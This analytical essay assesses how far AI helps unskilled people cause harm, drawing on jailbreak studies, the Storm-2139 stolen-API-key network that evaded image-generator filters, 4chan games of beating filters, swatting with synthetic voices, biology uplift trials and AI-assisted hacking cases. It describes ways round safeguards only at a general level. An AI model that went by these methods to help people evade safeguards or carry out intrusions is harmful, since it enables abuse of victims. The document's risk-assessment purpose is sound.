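| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
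|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The first column is high because the rules also covered topics like legal and financial advice, which the model often gave anyway. Jailbreaks made more difference to dangerous requests. In March, the model answered about 1% of fraud questions without a jailbreak and 63% with one.

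By November, someone who pasted in the average jailbreak was much less likely to get an answer than someone who just asked the question. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard that recognised jailbreaks. But three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time, and small changes in wording made some of the others work again, usually within ten tries.

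A delay of 23 days mattered little in 2023. A popular jailbreak first posted in early February would probably still have worked on the June version, and might have kept working until November. An unskilled user who found it on a website a few weeks late had missed only a small part of the time it worked. The same delay would matter far more if developers blocked new jailbreaks within days.

Some Discord users tried to make their jailbreaks last longer by asking others not to repost them on public platforms, where they feared the jailbreaks would be detected. One cluster of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. It last appeared in the collection about seven weeks after it reached the website.

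This secrecy makes working jailbreaks harder for the baseline user to find. Developers can most easily find and block the jailbreaks that anyone can find, while those that last longest may circulate among people who know which server to join. The researchers found their six servers through a public directory, so they would have missed any group that was seriously trying to hide.

### Do most shared jailbreaks fail?

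More recent tests are much less alarming. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They used software to rewrite each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced harmful content in only 2% of attempts, refused 53%, and gave partial or ambiguous replies to 45%. Success rates ranged from 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Only about one in six of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models, so a person who copied a prompt meant for one chatbot would often have found that it failed on another.

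If these figures are right, a forum with 200,000 members may mostly be sharing prompts that don't work. But the comparison with 2023 exaggerates the improvement. The earlier tests used jailbreaks from the most popular clusters and counted any real answer to a forbidden question as a success, even when the question was a request for financial advice. Gasmi and colleagues tested prompts picked out by their monitoring software and counted only harmful content. Their 2% is also an average over all 71 rewrites, some of which may have broken a prompt that worked as posted. In a separate analysis of about 22,000 tests, they report success rates of 11% and 17% but don't explain why these are so much higher.

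The average may be the wrong figure to look at anyway. A person working alone has to sit through the failures, but on a forum others have already done so, and a prompt that gets votes and grateful comments has worked for somebody. Newcomers can start from that prompt, just as beginners on the deepfake forums started from an educator's guide. They depend on how well the best current prompt works and how long it stays current, and an average over everything on the forum is a poor measure of either.

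*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) makes the most optimistic case. Creo and colleagues analysed more than two million real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats, even in collections from people who were deliberately trying to break the models. In the one collection that covered a long enough period to show changes over time, users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute this drop to model updates, and conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a low level of sophistication and that defenders can get ahead of them.

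Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. That includes people who merely swear at a chatbot and leaves out anyone who politely asks for help with a fraud. Replies became less toxic in June 2023, but the popular jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked about as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. A developer can apparently improve how a model handles messages that ordinary users write themselves without making it more resistant to the jailbreaks they paste in. Creo and colleagues themselves warn that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks, which laypeople could then replicate.

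The models in all of these tests are now well over a year old, but a more recent case shows that a single bypass can still work on more than one company's product. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that researchers at the company Mindgard had used a simple prompt to get sexual and violent images from Grok. The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT. The report does not show that any novice had the jailbreak, but using it would not require the skills of the professionals who found it.

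Still, the systematic tests support the sceptical reading for text. A typical jailbreak from a public forum probably does little for an unskilled person, and a forum's size is almost no guide to the harm its members can do. Those tests do not cover image generators, which matter more for the teenager with the image editor. The evidence on images comes from individual cases, and in some of them the person who wanted the picture did not need a jailbreak.

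### Storm-2139: selling access

In July 2024, a Microsoft security team learned that someone had stolen a customer's API key, a code that gives software access to a paid service. The thief was using it to get around the safeguards of an image generator and make sexualised pictures of celebrities. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. According to Microsoft, the customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform.

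Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group behind this Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. The creators developed the tools, and the providers modified them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and payment. The users made the images. In court, Microsoft alleged that six people had built the tools and ten others had used them.

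Each role required different knowledge. Creators had to understand how the AI service recognised its customers and how to hide the traffic passing through. Providers had to adapt the creators' software and keep a service running for other people, but they did not have to invent the software. Users had to find a provider and follow the detailed instructions that came with the access. When a filter blocked a prompt, they changed it and tried again, and they told each other what had worked. This took persistence and some ingenuity with words, but no programming.

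A stolen key also gave users some anonymity, because their requests arrived under a paying customer's name instead of their own. An assessor who tested the image generator by signing up as an ordinary user would not have discovered this route.

The number of people who used the service is unclear. One anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy (a server that passes on other people's requests) with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the number, and the sender was trying to blame others.

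Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court order allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began accusing one another. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others sent the lawyers tips. This helped the company name four defendants in February 2025, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its diagram of the network shows one as a creator and the other three as providers. By May, investigators were referring other people to the police, and Microsoft said it had fixed the weaknesses in its filters.

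This is the company's own account of its success, and it does not cover what happened to the users. It does suggest that a network of this kind is easiest to attack near the top, since seizing one website cut off everyone who depended on it, however many there were. The legal action targeted people with more skill than the baseline user, even though the baseline user made the pictures.

### Passing on the pictures

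The best-known output of a jailbreak community is a set of sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, which reached millions of people on social media in late January 2024. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan, where users made a game of getting image generators to produce lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* describes daily competitions that had gone on for weeks. Users tried to get around the filters of tools including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E.

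According to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, the pictures drew millions of views on other platforms, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. OpenAI said nobody had made them with ChatGPT or its API. Microsoft was still investigating but said it had strengthened its safeguards. Graphika's analyst said Swift was not the public figure these 4chan users targeted most often.

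The pictures were already circulating when Microsoft strengthened its filters, so the speed of the fix made no difference to Swift. People could pass the pictures on without any interest in beating filters. The game is also a reason to doubt that friction always discourages casual misuse, because a stronger filter may just make the next round more interesting to someone who enjoys beating filters.

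Others asked a member of such a community to do the work. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), which eight senators sent to six technology companies, cites an example that WIRED had reported. In a Reddit community devoted to evading AI safeguards, one user asked for a photograph of a woman in a sari to be changed so that she appeared to be wearing a bikini, and another user promptly did it. Reddit later removed the community. Someone can therefore benefit from a jailbreak without ever seeing it, though a single granted request is little evidence of the usual odds, which were poor on 4chan.

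Safeguards on the mainstream generators seem to have changed what these communities do. *Abusing Athletes*, a Graphika report by Cristina López G., describes 4chan users who made sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics. Earlier users of the same boards had shared tips for jailbreaking mainstream models, but these users shared adapters for models they ran on their own computers. López G. attributes the change partly to wider access to AI tools and partly to tighter moderation by the mainstream services.

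Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes Emanuel Maiberg, a 404 Media journalist who has followed one Telegram group for about two years. The group's members were still finding ways around the safeguards of hosted image generators, mostly to harass and abuse women. Maiberg judged that some companies prevented this better than others.

The sceptical reading is right that many jailbreaks are short-lived, but the move to adapters makes this less reassuring for developers. A company can block a jailbreak on its own servers, so that it stops working for everyone who has copied it, but nobody can disable an adapter that people have already downloaded. Using that adapter also takes no more skill months later than it did at first.

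## What do swatting and harassment campaigns show?

A swatter needs a phone, the target's address and a story alarming enough to bring armed police, which is less than a deepfake maker needs. Axios' *"Swatting" incidents stoke fear in the DMV* (2024) traces the practice to gaming circles in the early 2000s. The K-12 School Shooting Database, which tracks violence and hoaxes at American schools, dates such false alarms to the 1970s. At least two innocent people have died after swatting calls, according to The Week (2024).

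Swatting is therefore a difficult case for the proposal. If an assessment should start with people who have little skill and can still do serious harm, swatters should be among the first it considers. But people have been swatting without AI for decades, so a new AI system might add almost no risk, even though the harm is among the worst an unskilled person can do.

### How common is swatting?

The FBI began a national count only on 1 May 2023, when it opened a shared database. In its flyer, the FBI (2023) invited interested police agencies to take part, so the count leaves out any that didn't. ABC7 News' *FBI creates a national database to track swatting* gave the first total, 129 incidents by late June. Axios reported that the total had reached 550 by the end of January 2024. Both figures work out at about two incidents a day, so they show no growth over those nine months.

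The Center Square's *FBI Won't Provide Number of Swatting Call Incidents for 2024* (2025) reports that the FBI declined to release a total for that year, and PolitiFact notes that the database is not public. Because the official figures stop before 2024, nobody outside the FBI can use them to check whether swatting increased as AI voices improved.

Other organisations count hoaxes at schools. By April 2023, the Educator's School Safety Network, a nonprofit, had recorded 401 false reports that school year, according to Axios' *"Unprecedented" wave of fake threats at schools causes terror* (2023). PolitiFact reports 853 school incidents between January 2023 and June 2024.

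The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 850 for the 2023–24 school year alone, which may be the same count applied to a shorter period. The Alliance shares information about threats among American emergency services. From December 2025 to January 2026, it also surveyed emergency call centre workers about the previous year, together with APCO, their professional association.

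| Swatting incidents in the past year | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| 1 to 5 | 473 |
| 6 to 10 | 100 |
| More than 10 | 68 |
| Could not say | 60 |

Taking the lowest number in each band gives at least 1,821 incidents from only 766 respondents, more than twice the FBI's rate of two a day. The true number could be lower if several respondents worked at the same centre or several centres handled the same hoax. Centres with a swatting problem were probably also more likely to answer.

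The survey helps explain why the FBI's count was low. Only 152 respondents said they notified the FBI, while 598 reported incidents to local investigators. Agencies also have no common definition of swatting, and many file it under headings such as "false alarm".

The choice of unit can affect a count of incidents as much as missing reports can. PolitiFact describes more than 100 threats that hit more than 1,000 institutions in two months. An analyst could count these as 100 incidents or 1,000, but couldn't tell from either number how many people made the threats.

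### Torswats

According to court records, Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024. He was 16 when he made most of them, according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of 'Swatting' Calls*. He threatened schools, universities, religious institutions and officials, usually with bombs or mass shootings. Sometimes officers entered a home with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside.

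Filion pleaded guilty to four counts of making threats. In February 2025 a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Filion* (2025), three years of supervised release. Prosecutors did not charge every call because there were too many.

The Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* says that Filion acted "for both profit and recreation" and advertised his services online, but gives no prices. Vice reported the prices after investigating a Telegram account called Torswats in spring 2023. Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 for an "extreme swatting", in which police would handcuff the victim and search the house. Returning customers got a discount.

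The Week describes Filion as the suspected mastermind behind Torswats, but it also reports that a new message appeared on the channel two days after his arrest. Somebody else may have had access to the account, so Filion may not have made every call attributed to it.

Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings of calls, and Vice's reporters judged that all but two used a synthetic voice. The caller could apparently change the words almost in real time to answer a dispatcher's questions. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that the threats against one local high school came in "an automated or synthesized voice".

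Vice could not establish whether the voice came from an AI tool or from an older kind of speech program. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, does not identify the tool either, and the Justice Department's announcements do not mention AI. The use of a synthetic voice is well established, but it is only a plausible guess that generative AI produced it.

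Whatever the tool was, it disguised the caller, and Vice suggests that it also let Torswats make many calls with little effort. Earlier swatters had already disguised themselves with voice changers, and there is little evidence in the record that the tool saved effort. Filion wrote in January 2023 that he had first swatted someone two or three years earlier and had turned swatting into a business six to nine months earlier. Torswats later claimed to have made a call in his own voice, and that call began with much the same script. The synthetic voice may have made him harder to identify, but he could evidently make the calls without it.

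Filion's customers may have been less skilled than he was. Authorities charged a 16-year-old boy who had allegedly ordered the threats against the Dubuque school. A customer like this needs some cryptocurrency and a Telegram account, and does not have to speak to a dispatcher. The service is a ready-made tool for him, just as a nudification app is for someone who can't edit photographs.

### The calls to universities

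In August 2025, false reports of gunmen sent American universities into lockdown just as students were returning. In *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*, the Center for Internet Security judged with high confidence that a swatting group called Purgatory was "very likely" responsible for calls about at least ten universities over five days. Purgatory was part of the Com, a loose online network whose members commit a range of crimes. The Center, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security, based its judgement partly on online evidence that one member of Purgatory had placed calls about universities in Tennessee and Pennsylvania on 21 August.

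The Public Safety Threat Alliance says the group used Google Voice, an ordinary service for making phone calls over the internet. Neither account describes an AI-generated voice, so on this evidence AI added nothing measurable. The calls reached at least ten campuses because internet telephony is cheap and works from anywhere, and because police have to respond to a report of a gunman.

According to the Center, Purgatory has been inactive since late 2025, but its members have appeared in similar groups. The same people seem to be carrying on under another name.

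The university calls also do not seem to have been motivated by a personal grudge. In a notice from August 2026, the FBI said that swatters had traditionally targeted individuals they disliked, but that it now saw a shift towards schools, hospitals, government buildings and other public places, often in coordinated campaigns against many locations at once. Private homes were still the most common target in the Alliance's survey. Some of those calls still stem from gaming disputes, personal vendettas or extortion.

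### How good is the evidence of AI use?

Police and dispatchers have reported AI in several other cases, but they rarely explain how they recognised it. In August 2023, a false report of a gunman led to the evacuation of three Senate office buildings in Washington. Capitol Police said the caller was overseas and had used AI to create the sound of screaming and breaking glass, according to Roll Call's *Surge in false swatting calls adds to lawmaker security concerns* (2024). This official finding about a specific call is stronger evidence than Axios' general remark in 2023 that many school hoaxes were "computer generated", which could also describe automated calls that play a recording.

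The clearest 2026 case is an extortion attempt in March, when a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb. The Alliance took the case from a regional intelligence centre's report and does not give the evidence that the voice was AI-generated. The caller withheld personal details and police could not trace the number, so the voice was one of several things hiding the caller's identity.

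The Alliance's survey also produced 262 reports of AI-generated voices, based on dispatchers noticing a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. These signs are poor tests for AI, because old speech software sounds robotic and a nervous teenager reading from a script can too. The FBI lists callers who seem to be reading aloud, or who sound too calm for the emergency they describe, among the general signs of swatting. A good AI voice would not sound robotic, so a dispatcher might never suspect it. The 262 reports could therefore overstate or understate the use of AI voices.

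Diaz (2026), in *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, reported for NPR that swatters were increasingly using synthetic voices and sound effects to make "remarkably believable" calls. If so, the most important change since Torswats may be that the calls are more convincing. A 14-year-old boy whose voice would once have given him away could now sound like a frightened adult.

Background noise may matter more than the voice. The Alliance considers recorded gunfire and screams "far more dangerous" than a suspicious voice, because they overwhelm a dispatcher's doubts. But a swatter could take these sounds from a film. AI makes it easier to produce noises that match the story, which is probably a small improvement over searching for a suitable clip.

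If AI had greatly reduced the work of swatting, competition might have lowered the price. But the Alliance still gives $50 to $75 as a typical fee in 2026, the same range that Torswats advertised in 2023. The Alliance may only be repeating the older figures, and sellers could be keeping the savings. Even so, the price is no evidence that AI has made swatting cheaper.

### Harassment through new products

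AI has made a clearer difference to harassment when a company released a product that did part of the work. The simplest example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which trolls manipulated in March 2016, some of them just by telling it to repeat what they had written. Tay saved these trolls little effort, since they wrote the abuse themselves, but it gave them an audience and put a large company's name on their words. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users.

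Voice cloning let harassers imitate other people's voices, which had previously taken a skilled impressionist. In January 2023, ElevenLabs released a tool that could copy a person's voice from a short recording and make it read any text. Users of 4chan were soon posting clips in which celebrities seemed to make racist or violent remarks. ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and restricted cloning to paying customers.

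A small fee would hardly stop a committed harasser, but it means nobody can try something nasty for free on a whim. It also leaves a payment record, which makes the user less anonymous. X made the same kind of change three years later when it limited Grok's public image editing to paying subscribers.

The following month, according to Vice, someone harassed a series of voice actors by having an AI program read out their home addresses. Publishing someone's address is threatening in any form, and the harasser could have typed the addresses instead. The synthetic voice presumably made this worse for people who make their living with their voices, but most of the harm came from publishing the addresses.

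### Finding the target

A swatter also has to know where the victim lives. According to the Alliance, callers collect relatives' names, workplaces and the layouts of homes from leaked data, social media and companies that sell personal information. They work these details into the call so that the dispatcher believes they are at the scene. In one of the calls to which Filion pleaded guilty, he pretended to be a senior federal law enforcement officer, gave the officer's real home address and claimed to have killed the officer's mother.

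This research takes more patience than any other part of swatting, so AI could help an unskilled person most here. A model that can search the web and compare what it finds could connect an anonymous gaming account to a name, and the name to a street. However, the Alliance does not report any swatter using AI this way, and the older methods were enough for hundreds of calls. A developer who tested only whether a model would write a bomb threat would miss this use, because each search might look like an ordinary request to find an old friend.

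### Many offenders or many offences?

The proposal assumes that unskilled offenders are numerous, but a large number of offences does not establish that, because a few people may commit many of them. Four hundred hoax calls could come from 400 people who each made one in anger, or from one teenager who makes them for paying customers.

Swatting looks closer to the second pattern. If Filion called at a steady pace, he made nearly 190 calls during the months in which the FBI logged its first 550 incidents, or about a third as many, although the database may have missed a lot of his calls. Ashton Connor Garcia of Bremerton, Washington, admitted in a plea agreement to 20 false reports across the United States and Canada, according to the Justice Department. He used the threat of swatting to extort money and sexually explicit photographs. PolitiFact reports that investigators have linked some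 individuals to dozens of incidents each.

These cases cover only people whom police caught, and prolific offenders are easier to catch, so they may exaggerate how concentrated swatting is. But poor records can hide the concentration. The Alliance warns that one caller could target five neighbouring counties from the same number without any of their call centres making the connection in time, and each would record a separate unknown offender.

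Grok's image editing followed the other pattern, in which requests came from a great many users. The difference affects which safeguards help. Suppose a company bans every account after its first abusive request. If 400 people each make one request and would never have made another, the bans prevent nothing. If one person would have made all 400, a ban after the first could prevent the other 399, as long as that person can't open a new account.

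Bans are hard to enforce against swatters because callers can get and discard internet phone numbers in seconds. An effective ban has to be tied to something harder to replace, such as a verified identity or a means of payment.

Limiting a feature works on both patterns because it also stops people who have never offended before. For example, a company could block voice cloning from uploaded recordings or prevent its voice generator from reading out bomb threats. Blocking voice cloning would also affect people with honest reasons to clone a voice, while a ban affects only the people banned, including any banned by mistake.

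Swatting for hire combines the two patterns. One caller may serve many customers. Torswats numbered its recordings up to 170 but did not reveal how many people had paid for them. Arresting the caller cuts off all of the customers for a while. But if an AI agent could hold a convincing conversation with a dispatcher by itself, each customer could place the call without hiring anyone. As with deepfakes, the number of people who make these calls today would then be a poor guide to how many people want them made.

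## How much does AI add to what a novice can do?

Alan Filion could evidently make his swatting calls without a synthetic voice, but court cases rarely show so clearly what an offender could have done without a tool. An uplift trial is an experiment designed to find out. Researchers randomly split people of similar ability into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use AI models, while the control group gets only what people had before, usually an ordinary internet connection. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ in little else, so the gap between their success rates is an estimate of the uplift.

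Zhang lists three main methods of evaluating misuse: automated tests, which put questions directly to the model; red-teaming, in which experts attack it; and uplift trials. Only uplift trials involve watching an unskilled person at work.

Two trials published in February 2026 tested novices on biology, where developers worry that a model could replace years of training. Their results seem to conflict.

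### Novices answering questions

Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the more alarming trial with several academic researchers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, had up to 13 hours for the longest, and could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025. This Zhang is not the author of the taxonomy.

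The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times, while the odds of a correct answer rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The uplift was about 12 percentage points, and the assisted novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The questions were very hard, though. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts with internet access but no models scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably lowered their scores.

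The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while the assisted novices scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, which suggests that novices' own judgement sometimes lowered their scores.

Models gave novices no benefit on one task, a long virology design exercise in which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Everyone had received the published paper describing the method, which Zhang and colleagues suspect left the models with less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

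The short-answer results came from only ten people, none with a scientific background, who alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, so they were probably better at using a chatbot than the least skilled malicious user would be.

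In the same trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. But some of these participants may never have encountered a safeguard, because some of the questions may not have triggered any.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them access to both AI models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone.

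Participants spent four hours a day in a working laboratory for eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used a model. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so blocked requests cannot account for a poor result.

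To count as a success, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people with AI models completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

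The model group mostly did better on the other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached 21 of them.

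After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all, and a gain as large as the one on written questions looks unlikely.

### Why the results differ

Both trials relied mainly on models from the same few months, so their results differ mostly because the tasks did. In a written question, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right words. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that the people who used models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

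Some of the work also took manual skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination, which a model can explain but the novice still has to do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold and move the equipment. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture, so the models had only their descriptions, as beginners, of what was in the dish.

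Laboratory work is a chain of steps, and good help with one step cannot make up for failure at another. Participants with models had an advantage in growing cells, for which the models gave usable instructions. For assembling DNA, however, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

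Neither trial shows what a novice could do today. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have had more practice with them. But the laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The trials also provide little evidence about the personal harms that the proposal covers. Someone who gets virology instructions from a model still has to do most of the work, whereas an image generator gives a teenager a finished fake. Hacking falls somewhere between the two, because a model can write and run the commands to break into a computer, but the owner may have secured it against them.

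### Hackers who depended on AI

Much of the public evidence on low-skill hackers comes from companies that caught them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes people who misused its Claude models. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attack on a common brand of firewall, a device that guards an organisation's network.

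| Attacker | Ability without AI | What the AI did | Where the attack failed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in Britain | Apparently unable to write encryption or fix faults | Wrote the ransomware and the code that hid it from security software | Anthropic banned the account |
| North Korean IT workers | Apparently unable to write basic code or professional English | Prepared applications and interview answers, then helped with the daily work | Anthropic banned the accounts |
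| Data extortionist | Unclear, but supplied detailed attack methods | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data and wrote ransom notes | Some attempts to evade detection failed, and Anthropic banned the accounts |
| FortiGate attacker | Could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs | Planned attacks, wrote tools and supplied commands | Repeatedly failed against well-maintained systems |

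The ransomware seller used criminal forums to sell ready-made software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Prices ranged from $400 to $1,200. Unskilled users on the deepfake forums depended on people with some skill, but this seller apparently had little. If such sellers become common, the number of skilled people will no longer limit how many tools unskilled users can get.

Anthropic inferred this lack of skill from the seller's conversations with Claude. Those conversations are reasonable evidence, but capable programmers also ask AI to do work they could do themselves. Anthropic also does not report whether any buyer used the ransomware successfully, and people who sell to criminals have an incentive to exaggerate.

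The North Koreans' questions are clearer evidence of low skill. They asked how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant. Yet about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with having a job, and their employers seemed satisfied with their work. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years. These workers lacked skill but had a government's backing, which shows why OASIS was right to keep skill separate from resources.

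The extortionist affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude Code, a tool that can do programming work by itself, did much of the hacking. But the extortionist had given it a file of detailed attack methods, and Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team than that it lets a beginner do so.

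#### The FortiGate attack

AWS had unusually good evidence because the attacker had left plans, tools and stolen data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The files included the attacker's notes on what went wrong.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They scanned the internet for login pages that should not have been public and tried common passwords on devices that required only a password, so they did not need to find a flaw in the firewalls. From there they entered some organisations' internal networks, and in a few cases stole every password in the system. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before using ransomware, but AWS does not report that they used any.

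The AI's commands were technically accurate, but when a network differed from the plan, the attacker had trouble adapting and could not fix an attack that failed. Many targets had installed security updates or closed the connections the attacker needed. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually responded to such defences by moving on to an easier target. The novices in Active Site's laboratory, who could not switch to an easier experiment, had similar trouble when the models gave them the wrong materials.

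Measuring uplift as a difference between success rates would miss most of what AI did for this attacker. Suppose someone breaks into 1% of the firewalls they try, with or without AI, so their uplift per attempt is zero. If AI lets them try 60,000 firewalls instead of 600, they will break into 600 instead of six. An uplift trial that gives everyone the same task and counts who finishes cannot detect this gain.

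### Faster attacks, and worse ones

By autumn 2026, security companies disagreed openly about how much AI was helping attackers. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises a September report by Google's threat analysts. Its main example is the criminal group TeamPCP, which planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents.

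TeamPCP had been tampering with widely used open-source software since March and had written its own malware, so its members were not novices. The group matters here mainly because it could supply novices with tools and methods. Two of its programs are now public, and Google's analysts expect others to copy its methods. Google had also found that the underground market in AI tools for phishing and malware matured during 2025, and concluded that this had lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers.

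In a talk in November, Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her evidence in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that does not work, or that does something different from what its code comments describe. TA4903, an established group of fraudsters, used to write convincing emails in the name of American government agencies. Since it adopted AI, its emails often haven't matched their subject lines or attachments, and some have been blank.

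Larson found similar problems in more advanced work. In August, attackers used language models to write code that exploited a set of browser flaws, using the notes released with the security updates. The code often malfunctioned and generated so much activity that defenders could easily detect it.

The two sides may be looking at different attacks. A company that investigates misuse publishes its most notable cases, while a company that filters its customers' email sees many crude attacks. Proofpoint may also find it easier to recognise AI in bad code than in good code. Larson accepts that AI has made attacks faster and easier to repeat on a large scale. A criminal who sends a million clumsy emails may do more damage than one who writes a hundred good ones, and Larson's examples don't show which does more.

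Her examples show that AI can make a competent attacker worse. TA4903 already had working methods and apparently stopped checking the results. The same flawed emails might have been an improvement for a novice.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

Novices have more room to improve, which is the simplest reason to think AI helps them most. But experts can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their study.

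Both arguments can be right, because AI might help novices more with easy attacks and experts more with hard ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, a novice attacking a firewall with an obvious password might succeed 10% of the time alone and 80% with AI, while an expert succeeds 95% of the time either way. Against a well-maintained network, the novice might always fail, even with AI, while AI raises the expert's success rate from 10% to 30%.

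The February trials cannot answer this question, because neither gave models to experts. The most useful evidence on real attackers comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted.

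Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When the researchers took skill out of the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* adds that the least skilled people used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

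Evidence that unskilled attackers do nearly as much with AI as skilled ones, and could do far less without it, would support the claim that AI helps novices most. The score is limited evidence of this because it measures how worrying a case looked to Anthropic, not whether an attack succeeded, and nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid detection and any case with too little detail to analyse.

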